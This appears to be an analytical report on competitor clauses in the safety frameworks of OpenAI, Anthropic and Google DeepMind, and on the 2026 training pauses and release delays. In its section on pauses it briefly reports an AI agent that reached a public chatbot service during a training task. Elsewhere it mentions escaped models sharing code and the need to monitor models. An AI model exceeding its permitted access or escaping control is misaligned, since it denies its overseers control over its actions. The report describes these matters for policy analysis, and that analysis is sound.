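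| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | None; it considers similar public models when judging misuse safeguards, and any similar models when judging security | None stated | An unnamed internal body | Nothing about the rival | No limit stated for misuse safeguards; security may match that of other developers |

### Does the rival have to release anything?

If a rival started training a dangerous model in January, finished it in April and released it in September, with poor safeguards throughout, the three companies could take it into account at different times. Under the clause it had in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards in March, when the rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI could act from April, if it met the clause's other conditions, because its clause covers models that a rival has developed, even if it has not released them. Google DeepMind could also cite the rival's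 model from April when judging its own security, but it could not cite the model when judging its safeguards against misuse until the release in September.

A company that relaxed its filters in March or April would be the easiest source of dangerous help until September. If the rival added better filters before the release, or canceled the release, the company would have weakened its safeguards in response to a danger that never reached the public.

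Anthropic's current policy gives the company a duty to delay when it has a clear lead. A rival's unreleased model can end that duty, because a training run could be enough to show that the lead is gone. This is easier to defend than the old clause, since a model that automates research can speed up its developer's work even if it is never released.

Anthropic takes a narrower view of rivals when it argues from marginal risk, which it defines as considering the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A model whose weights anyone can download fits this well, because its developer can't take it back, but a model still in training arguably doesn't, because its developer could still protect it properly.

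### What happens when the company isn't sure?

Uncertainty about a rival keeps the strict safeguards in place under OpenAI's clause, whereas under Anthropic's current policy it prevents the duties to delay from taking effect. For example, if Anthropic were 60% sure that no competitor was close to a highly capable model, it would probably be in the lead, but it would hardly have "clear evidence" of that, so it wouldn't have to delay.

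Google DeepMind doesn't specify how sure it must be, so it could give partial weight to an uncertain finding. In the earlier example, company A's release added 8 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack if B had no similar model, but only 1 in 1,000 if B had already released one without filters. If A is 60% sure that B's model is that dangerous, the expected increase is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8, or 3.8 in 1,000. A company that tolerates an increase of 5 in 1,000 could approve the release on this basis, despite a 40% chance that the true increase is 8 in 1,000. Google DeepMind doesn't describe making such a calculation, but its criteria for acceptable risk don't rule it out.

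OpenAI couldn't use its clause for weakening safeguards if it were only 60% sure that a rival had advanced. But it doesn't require rigorous confirmation in an ordinary safety review, so the same uncertain finding could still help justify a release.

Each company judges its rivals itself, although it benefits commercially if it concludes that a rival is careless. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework more broadly for relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability". Anthropic has the strongest advance check, because its board and the Trust must give approval when marginal risk plays a major role.

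The Trust can request outside reviewers, who would assess the report's reasoning and say where they disagree. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and withholds information from them only when it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Their review could be a useful test of claims about rivals, but Anthropic can approve the report before they finish.

### Must the company announce the change or only admit the risk?

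OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it has adjusted its safeguards, while Anthropic's clause of 2024 and 2025 required the company only to acknowledge the overall risk from AI. If OpenAI announced that it had stopped checking the identities of some biology users, outsiders would know that its safeguards had changed and could ask why. An acknowledgement from Anthropic that AI posed a high risk would alert officials to the danger, but wouldn't reveal which safeguard it had lowered.

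Under the old policy, outsiders could have learned that from the policy, since Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to publish new versions on or before the day they take effect, so outsiders may get no warning. OpenAI's clause has no deadline, though "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment" suggests an announcement at about the time of the adjustment.

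Anthropic can now also change its safeguards without amending the policy. It must report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report. These reports are due every three to six months, and each may leave out the 30 days before publication. A change made at the start of that period could therefore go unreported for about seven months. The analysis that Anthropic must produce for a significantly more capable model might come sooner, but might not mention the change.

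Anthropic's report should be fairly informative when it appears. The company must discuss the absolute risk that remains for each type of threat and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI could meet the disclosure duties in its clause without estimating the danger. Google DeepMind doesn't promise either company's kind of disclosure when a rival influences its decision.

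### What could confirm a rival's position?

A company needs to know, at least, whether a rival's model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are weak. Both are much easier to establish if the rival has published the model's weights.

OpenAI tests its own models on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests include troubleshooting laboratory work and using tools to order materials online. OpenAI could run the same tests on a rival's open-weight model.

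OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A weak result therefore doesn't prove that a model is below a threshold. This is less of a problem when the purpose is to show that a rival's model is dangerous, because a strong result is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Such a result can still mislead if the rival trained its model on similar questions. Automated tests also measure only proxies for real ability, so OpenAI may need slower work, such as laboratory studies, to check them.

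The safeguards on an open-weight model are usually easy to assess, because anyone who runs it on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and monitoring. The main exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material because its developer removed it from the training data. OpenAI lists filtering training data among its possible safeguards. A tester could try to teach the model the material and see how much time and expertise that takes.

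With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's system card (its published account of tests and safeguards), independent evaluations, and inferences from what the model does in public. Getting past the model's filters would show that they are weak and reveal something about the dangerous abilities behind them, but testers learn little about those abilities if the filters hold. Outsiders can therefore most easily confirm that a closed model is dangerous when its filters are weak, which is also when a rival is most likely to cite the model.

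An outside tester who gets one dangerous answer from a model hasn't shown that the developer's other safeguards are weak, because the developer might have closed the account before the tenth such answer. Protection against theft of the model's weights is even harder to judge, because outsiders can't see who has access to them or how well the company monitors its staff.

Independent comparisons of several developers' models can answer some of these questions. For example, a government institute might set 100 hacking tasks and find that the best closed model completes 60 and the best open-weight model 45. This would suggest that open-weight models are behind but not harmless. If the best closed model eight months earlier had completed 45 of the same tasks, the institute could estimate that the open-weight model is about eight months behind on this test.

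That would be good evidence about the baseline, because no company can prevent people from using an ability already available in a downloadable model. But 45 completed tasks wouldn't by themselves show that the model had crossed OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. The comparison wouldn't measure help with biological weapons or cover models that developers had built but not submitted. If the institute had tested a version of the closed model without its filters, the comparison also wouldn't show how well those filters work.

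Developers could make this easier by giving one another better evidence. Anthropic says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" that it prioritises safety, meaning ones others can understand and check, and hopes its competitors will too. It acknowledges in version 3.1 that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Until then, a company that wants to cite a rival has to gather and judge the evidence itself.

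### If a rival releases a dangerous biology model

In this hypothetical case, company B releases a closed chatbot that helps people with basic biology training make a known biological weapon. Testers can get past its filters within an hour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a public model with about the same ability, and each applies all the safeguards its framework requires.

OpenAI may relax its biology safeguards, but it first has to confirm that B's model is dangerous and poorly protected, which is unusually easy because B's filters are weak. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, which depends a lot on what it wants to relax. Letting a hundred well-vetted laboratories use OpenAI's model without filters might add almost no risk. Removing the filters for everyone would give attackers a second source of help, which they could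 use whenever B closed their accounts.

OpenAI must then announce the adjustment and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than B's. Because it promises to "keep" them stronger, it would presumably have to tighten them again if B fixed its filters. If OpenAI instead counted B's model only as baseline risk in an ordinary review, it would only have to publish its usual explanation of a major release, including any context about the model that was "decisive".

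Anthropic has less room to loosen its safeguards here than its 2026 rewrite might suggest. B's release doesn't change Anthropic's plan to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic says it expects to achieve its company plans "regardless of what any other company does". The duties to delay apply only if one of the models can also automate AI research.

If Anthropic still wanted weaker filters, it could amend the policy with the board's approval. It could also depart from its published practices and report the change later, though it should try hard to ensure that a lasting change doesn't significantly increase the risk. That would be difficult with filters, which Anthropic considers especially important for this threat. In 2025 it said that a widely usable trick for defeating the filters was more likely than theft of the weights to give large numbers of people unguarded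 access. If Anthropic argued from marginal risk, its next Risk Report might have to compare B's model and safeguards with its own, and might need approval from the board and the Trust.

Google DeepMind may count B's weak filters in favour of its own model when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It must first assess how well its own safeguards work, and an internal body must approve a release to outside users. It should also consider the scale of the release, so B's weak filters would support a small trial more strongly than a product with hundreds of millions of users.

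Google DeepMind doesn't have to stay more protective than B or tell the public that B's model influenced its decision, and it might see no reason to inform governments either. Google DeepMind might reconsider if B later fixed its filters, but its rule on when a new model version needs a full reassessment depends on changes in Google's own model, not in B's.

### If the rival hasn't released it

Now suppose B has finished the same model but uses it only internally. OpenAI's clause still covers B's model in principle, but OpenAI would struggle to meet the conditions because it couldn't test the model. It would need evidence such as a published safety report, a credible leak or information from a government. A rumour that B's researchers were alarmed by their own results wouldn't count as rigorous confirmation.

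The meaning of "comparable safeguards" would also be unclear for an unreleased model. During development, OpenAI requires strong security for a model with High biology capability, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before release to outsiders. If B had good security but no misuse filters yet, its protections would be comparable to what OpenAI had promised at the same stage. OpenAI could reasonably call B careless only if B secured the model's weights poorly.

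Even then, OpenAI would have to show that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That would be hard, because attackers couldn't yet use B's model instead. OpenAI would have a much better case if somebody had already stolen the weights and was distributing them. If it adjusted its safeguards, it would have to make the same announcement and provide the same supporting information as before.

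Anthropic's position would hardly change. It would keep its ASL-3 protections and could not easily describe the danger from B's unreleased model as unavoidable. If it relied on marginal risk anyway, it would have to publish what it knew about B, which might be very little. It could redact details from a confidential source.

Google DeepMind couldn't use B's model to justify weaker misuse safeguards, because the misuse comparison covers only publicly available models. It could still cite B's poor security to justify lower security for its own weights. This is the weakest use of a comparison with a rival, because the evidence would be hard to obtain and a thief might not know that B's model existed. Google DeepMind wouldn't have to publish its evidence or disclose that it had made the comparison.

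## Does any limit on overall risk remain once a clause is used?

None of the three companies limits overall risk once it uses a rival's carelessness to justify weakening its safeguards. OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the risk and must stay safer than the rival, but it can act no matter how high the overall risk already is. Google DeepMind limits only the risk that its own release adds. If Anthropic thinks the absolute risk is significant, it must disclose that, but it may still go ahead.

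### Three kinds of limit

A risk ceiling can apply to a single model, judged without regard to rivals' models, or to the combined risk from all developers' models. The "medium" limit in OpenAI's 2023 beta Preparedness Framework was close to a ceiling for single models. A ceiling on combined risk would be stricter, because a company might have to hold back a fairly safe model if other developers' models had already reached the limit.

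A limit on added risk restricts only how much the company itself increases risk. A rule to stay safer than a named rival compares the two companies' safeguards and doesn't measure risk.

| Framework | Risk ceiling | Limit on added risk | Rule to stay safer than a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | None | An adjustment may not "meaningfully increase" overall risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | None once Anthropic used the clause | None; Anthropic assumed the addition would be small | None |
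| Anthropic, 3.4 | None that holds whatever rivals do | Anthropic should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk | None, though it must match careful rivals in one scenario |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | None | The increase in the likelihood of misuse must be acceptable | None; matching others' security may be enough |

Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead resembles a limit on overall risk, but it ends when the lead does. Anthropic also promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, whatever rivals do. This sets a minimum strength for certain safeguards, but the risk can still rise as models improve.

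### Is OpenAI's condition a ceiling?

OpenAI's condition refers to "the overall risk of severe harm", but it limits only the risk that an adjustment adds, not the total. Suppose weaker safeguards would add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm. If the total was 1% before, it becomes 1.15%, and if it was 10%, it becomes 10.15%. A 5% ceiling on total risk would allow the adjustment in the first case and forbid it in the second. OpenAI's condition treats both cases alike because the increase is the same.

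OpenAI could reply that the meaning of "meaningfully" depends on context, and that its staff might regard any increase as meaningful when the world is already in serious danger. The wording allows this reading, but it also allows the opposite one, in which an extra 0.15 percentage points looks trivial next to 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends against judging increases as a share of the existing risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

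The condition also covers only the adjustment OpenAI is making at the time. Section 4.3 doesn't require OpenAI to add up its earlier adjustments or to count other companies' adjustments.

In November 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But those standards concern OpenAI's own models, and section 4.3 would let OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires.

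### How small additions accumulate

In an example with invented numbers, rivals' models carry a 1.0% yearly chance of severe harm. One company's model adds 0.05 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.20 with weakened ones. If the company weakens them, the total rises from 1.05% to 1.20%, and the company can truthfully report an increase of only 0.15 points.

Suppose five such companies face the same choice. The total risk is 1.25% if they all keep full safeguards, but it rises to 2.0% if they weaken their safeguards one after another.

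| Companies that have weakened their safeguards | Total yearly risk | Increase from the latest step | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.40% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 2 | 1.55% | 0.15 points | 0.30 points |
| 3 | 1.70% | 0.15 points | 0.45 points |
| 4 | 1.85% | 0.15 points | 0.60 points |
| 5 | 2.00% | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |

If each company accepts an increase of up to 0.2 points at its own step, all five steps pass. If the companies apply the same limit to the total increase since the start, only the first step passes. A ceiling of 1.5% would also stop the second company.

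The total grows faster if companies judge each increase as a share of the existing risk. If a rule let each step add 10% of the current total, the first step could add 0.125 points and each later step could add more. Eight steps would more than double the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that if developers use existing models as the baseline, the overall risk from AI could easily grow exponentially.

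Adding the percentages is a simplification, because two models could cause the same disaster. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post that criticizes this way of reasoning, acknowledges this in a footnote. The overlap hardly matters when the probabilities are this small. If the risks are independent, the final total is about 1.99% instead of 2.0%.

Overlap matters more when the risks are large. A commenter on the post imagined developers that each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. In this scenario, the world's fate depends on whether the first such AI is safe, which is only 10% likely. Two developers create an 86.4% chance of doom, and a third, equally reckless developer adds less than three points, raising it to about 89.3%.

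Risks can also be correlated. If all five companies' weakened safeguards shared a flaw that attackers would either find or miss, the five added risks could largely overlap, and the total might be closer to 1.2% than to 2%.

### A floor that falls with the weakest rival

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites. This sets a minimum, but the minimum falls whenever a rival with weaker safeguards appears. If that rival publishes its model's weights and anyone can run the model without filters, the promise requires almost no safeguards.

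The minimum doesn't rise again just because most other companies improve their safeguards. If ten developers improved their filters, OpenAI could still cite an eleventh that hadn't. Each new developer of a dangerous model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. After somebody publishes a model's weights, the minimum can hardly rise again, because people who have downloaded the model can keep it.

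The rule also does not account for how many people use each model. Suppose the rival's model receives 10 misuse attempts a year and blocks 9, while OpenAI's receives 1,000 and blocks 950. OpenAI's is more protective, blocking 95% against 90%, yet 50 attempts succeed on it and only 1 on the rival's. OpenAI would have to rely on its condition about overall risk to catch a case like this.

When Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies, better safeguards at those competitors raise the standard Anthropic has to meet.

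### The case for judging by added risk

In the first example, a company that keeps its full safeguards holds the total risk at 1.05% instead of 1.20%. Most of the risk remains, and the company alone pays for its safeguards, which can be expensive. For example, Constantin reported a compute overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

Even critics see the appeal of this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), calls it intuitively reasonable for a company to ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. The brief also points out that added risk is easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their likelihood, so nobody can say with confidence whether the total risk is 1.2% or 2%. It is more feasible to test whether a new model helps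 an attacker more than the tools the attacker already has.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that limits for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, usually apply to the risk that AI adds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". These are good reasons to measure added risk, but they leave open whether a rival's AI model should count as an existing tool.

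If careless rivals push total risk above a ceiling, a careful company bound by that ceiling must stop while they carry on. Stopping may do little good, and the rivals in effect decide whether the company can operate. A ceiling on the risk from each company's own model avoids this problem, because a company can meet it whatever the others do.

### The case for a ceiling

One company's restraint may change little, but in the example, restraint by all five cuts the total risk by more than a third, from 2.0% to 1.25%. A company can reasonably judge a single decision by the risk it adds if everyone else's behaviour is fixed. But clauses in safety frameworks are standing policies, and other companies can respond to them. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Meta, Microsoft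 and Amazon were among them.

A company that relaxes its safeguards can become the careless rival in another company's assessment. If OpenAI weakened its filters because of a newcomer, Google DeepMind could treat those weaker filters as a reason to release its own model. According to Williams and colleagues, standards could drop suddenly as other developers follow a single careless one, or many small increases in risk could build up unnoticed.

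A company might weaken its safeguards before a rival has advanced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect their rivals to build, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

The effect of a limit on added risk also depends on how the company divides its decisions. If the limit is 0.2 points per step, a single increase of 0.6 fails, but four increases of 0.15 all pass, although the total is the same. *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can therefore pass the test without slowing down, by taking smaller steps.

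The added risk may also be larger than the company thinks. The risk of misuse stays flat only if attackers know that the rival's model would help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. Accidents can increase as well, since a second chatbot that starts giving dangerous health advice harms people who never used the first. Two models that each carry a 1% risk of loss of control could together carry nearly twice that risk, and escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

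Each company's added risk can even be zero while the total harm is severe. In an analogy from the same brief, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four took none. But the five owners together caused the illness, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

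Meta's 2025 framework shows this problem especially clearly. A model reaches the framework's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models from different developers could each keep the other below the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

The brief finds few precedents for comparing safety with a competitor's. It says an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel it gives is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

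Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AI than in older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that some harms could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to improve gradually after accidents. Companies that limit only the risk they add themselves might therefore learn that total risk was too high only after a catastrophe.

### Does reporting absolute risk limit anything?

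Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk mainly provides information. In the example, Anthropic could state in its Risk Report that AI systems together create a 2% yearly chance of severe harm, that its own model accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, and that the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund describe the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high "even if it decides to proceed".

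The board or the Trust could still stop a model by refusing to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but Anthropic sets no level of risk at which they must refuse. Anthropic would also find it hard to continue after admitting in public that the benefits don't justify the risks. But Anthropic itself weighs the benefits and risks and decides whether the industry's risk counts as "high".

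The reports could be more useful in helping others set limits. A gradual rise in overall risk is easy to miss if each company publishes only the risk it adds. If all five companies in the example estimated the total every six months using the same method, readers could see it rise from 1.25% to 2.0%. But Anthropic doesn't promise a numerical estimate, and its reports alone wouldn't show whether other companies agreed.

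### What would keep the total down?

Several proposals start with the baseline for measuring added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. Without a shared baseline, two companies can each report a small increase in risk and mean different things. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help.

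*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparisons with other models can be useful but opposes relying on them alone. It especially opposes justifying the release of a model's weights by comparing the model with the developer's previous open release.

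Measuring a model's added risk against the world as it was on a fixed date would stop one company's weak safeguards from excusing another's. OpenAI and Anthropic already use such baselines, from 2021 and 2023 respectively, to judge how dangerous some models are before safeguards, and could use them to judge the safeguards too. Suppose the weakly protected model in the example would add 0.9 points if rivals' models did not exist, because attackers would have no substitute. A limit of 0.2 points against the fixed baseline would rule it out, even though it adds only 0.2 points in the world as it is. But twenty companies could each stay within that limit and together still add a large amount of risk.

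Companies could also agree on a floor, meaning minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic's promise about its ASL-3 protections is the closest existing example. If a floor kept each of the five companies from adding more than 0.10 points, the total couldn't pass 1.5% unless the other rivals' models became more dangerous. A floor is easier to check than a ceiling on risk, because auditors can test filters but can't observe a yearly probability. The floor would have to rise as models became more capable, or it would gradually protect less.

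Another option, which *marginal risk is bs* raises only in passing, is to limit how fast a developer may increase the risk. This would stop a company from splitting a large increase into small steps. Increases from different companies would still add up, since ten companies that each add one point a month together add ten points a month.

Someone would also have to divide any limit on total risk among the companies. With a ceiling of 1.5%, the first company in the example could weaken its safeguards and the other four couldn't, which rewards whoever moves first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a possible solution, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper takes its figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, such a system cuts the chance of catastrophe from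 75% to about 40% with three leading companies. These figures are illustrative judgements.

Even a government cap on each company's risk would not cap the total. If the three companies contributed equally and independently to the 40%, each would carry a risk of about 16%. Two more companies at the same cap would raise the total to about 57%.

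## Has any company used its clause, and do laws limit its use?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not known to have used a competitor clause to weaken their safeguards. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic instead delayed work on their most advanced models, while Google kept releasing new ones. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to justify changes to them. But each developer decides what its framework requires, so the law doesn't stop a company from writing a competitor clause and using it.

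### The record of use

Use of OpenAI's clause should be the easiest to detect, because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, discusses how competition affects its safety decisions but acknowledges no adjustment. A model's system card could contain an acknowledgement instead, but whether any does is unconfirmed. Still, the clause drew criticism almost as soon as OpenAI published it, so an actual adjustment would probably have attracted attention.

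OpenAI also writes in the post that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, it would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, as section 4.3 of its framework requires, unless the rival had published its model's weights.

Anthropic seems never to have used its old clause. When it replaced the clause in February 2026, it wrote that no careless rival had yet forced it to weaken its safeguards. It can still argue in a Risk Report from marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what rivals' models already pose, but it is unconfirmed whether any report since February makes that argument.

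The lack of an announcement from Google DeepMind is much weaker evidence that it hasn't used its clause. The company doesn't promise to disclose when other developers' models affect a decision, so it could have relied on a rival's weak safeguards without outsiders knowing.

### Did the frameworks require the pauses and delays?

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

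OpenAI's framework may well have required the pause. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity at the start of September. If the paused models were Critical too, and an agent had just got past its restrictions, OpenAI could hardly claim that its safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI doesn't mention the framework in its November post, and presents the pause as an example of decisions it must make without knowing what others are doing.

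OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to explain under the framework, which forbids the company from releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI said the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. It wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

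Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computing clusters. Smaller research projects continue.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says the pause will last until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse.

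Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required any of these steps. The policy's duties to delay cover only models that can automate or greatly accelerate research, and they also depend on the positions of Anthropic's rivals. Chief executive Dario Amodei said US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to establish the clear lead that one of these duties requires. Amodei (2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay.

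Anthropic may be getting closer to having such a model, though. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. But the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold covers AI capabilities overall and uses an earlier baseline.

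Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google kept up its pace, but that doesn't show that it weakened its safeguards, because its framework gives it no reason to stop if those safeguards are adequate. Anthropic had also kept releasing models until shortly before its announcement. Two new versions came out on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

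### Do rivals force safeguards down?

These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the companies' argument, that a developer would lose too much by being more careful than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time in a close race, with no assurance that Google would do the same. Anthropic did so partly to protect its model's weights, even though the collective-action argument seems most persuasive for that safeguard.

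The delay's effect on Anthropic is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise may not reflect what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy them regardless.

Outsiders also can't check the delay directly. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is finished. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

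Anthropic had previously held a model back for longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company kept Mythos from general release from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is better evidence than the six-week delay that Anthropic will accept a substantial loss. It also supports the companies' claim that a company loses some of its lead by being careful.

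None of these cases shows what a company would do in the situation its competitor clause describes. OpenAI was dealing with failures in its own systems and might have had to stop even without rivals. Neither company said it was keeping strong safeguards despite a rival's release of a dangerous, poorly protected model. A company might accept a delay of six weeks but not one of two years, particularly if customers were leaving for that rival.

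Amodei also argues that competition can raise safeguards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access after Anthropic did. But he adds that neither company has fully kept this commitment, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

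In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens Anthropic's argument that it must not fall behind. A careful company in second place would presumably lose some influence, but it could still attract staff and set an example.

### The November proposals

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both called for common rules on 30 November. Amodei wants legislation for companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, and suggests five principles:

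- Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and audit companies. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
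- Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to keep humans involved as AI does more of the work of building AI. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research. If a company completed a major new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave 106 days to use each one for research on the next, while a 90-day wait would leave 30. Outsiders may find even the 14-day rule hard to check because, as Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

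The last principle would remove much of the justification for a competitor clause. If authorities could block any poorly protected model, a careful company wouldn't have to compete against one from a developer subject to the law. But a US law presumably wouldn't cover Chinese developers, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, which is much the same argument the companies make about their rivals.

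In a company post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. They could change as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

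OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the actual next piece of text a one in four chance, its perplexity is 4. At one in two, it is 2, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI thinks the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

A common measure could help companies confirm a rival's position by giving them comparable evidence of how capable one another's models are. Perplexity can't yet serve as that measure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its scores, but outsiders can't verify them. A perplexity score also wouldn't show how well a rival protects its model.

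The OpenAI post builds on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for common limits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he hadn't specified the milestone developers would have to reach before passing a limit, or who would check it. The later post describes the milestone more clearly, but still doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limits. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI doesn't call for legislation in the post. If one developer refused to join a voluntary standard, the original problem would remain, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would still keep to the standard in that case.

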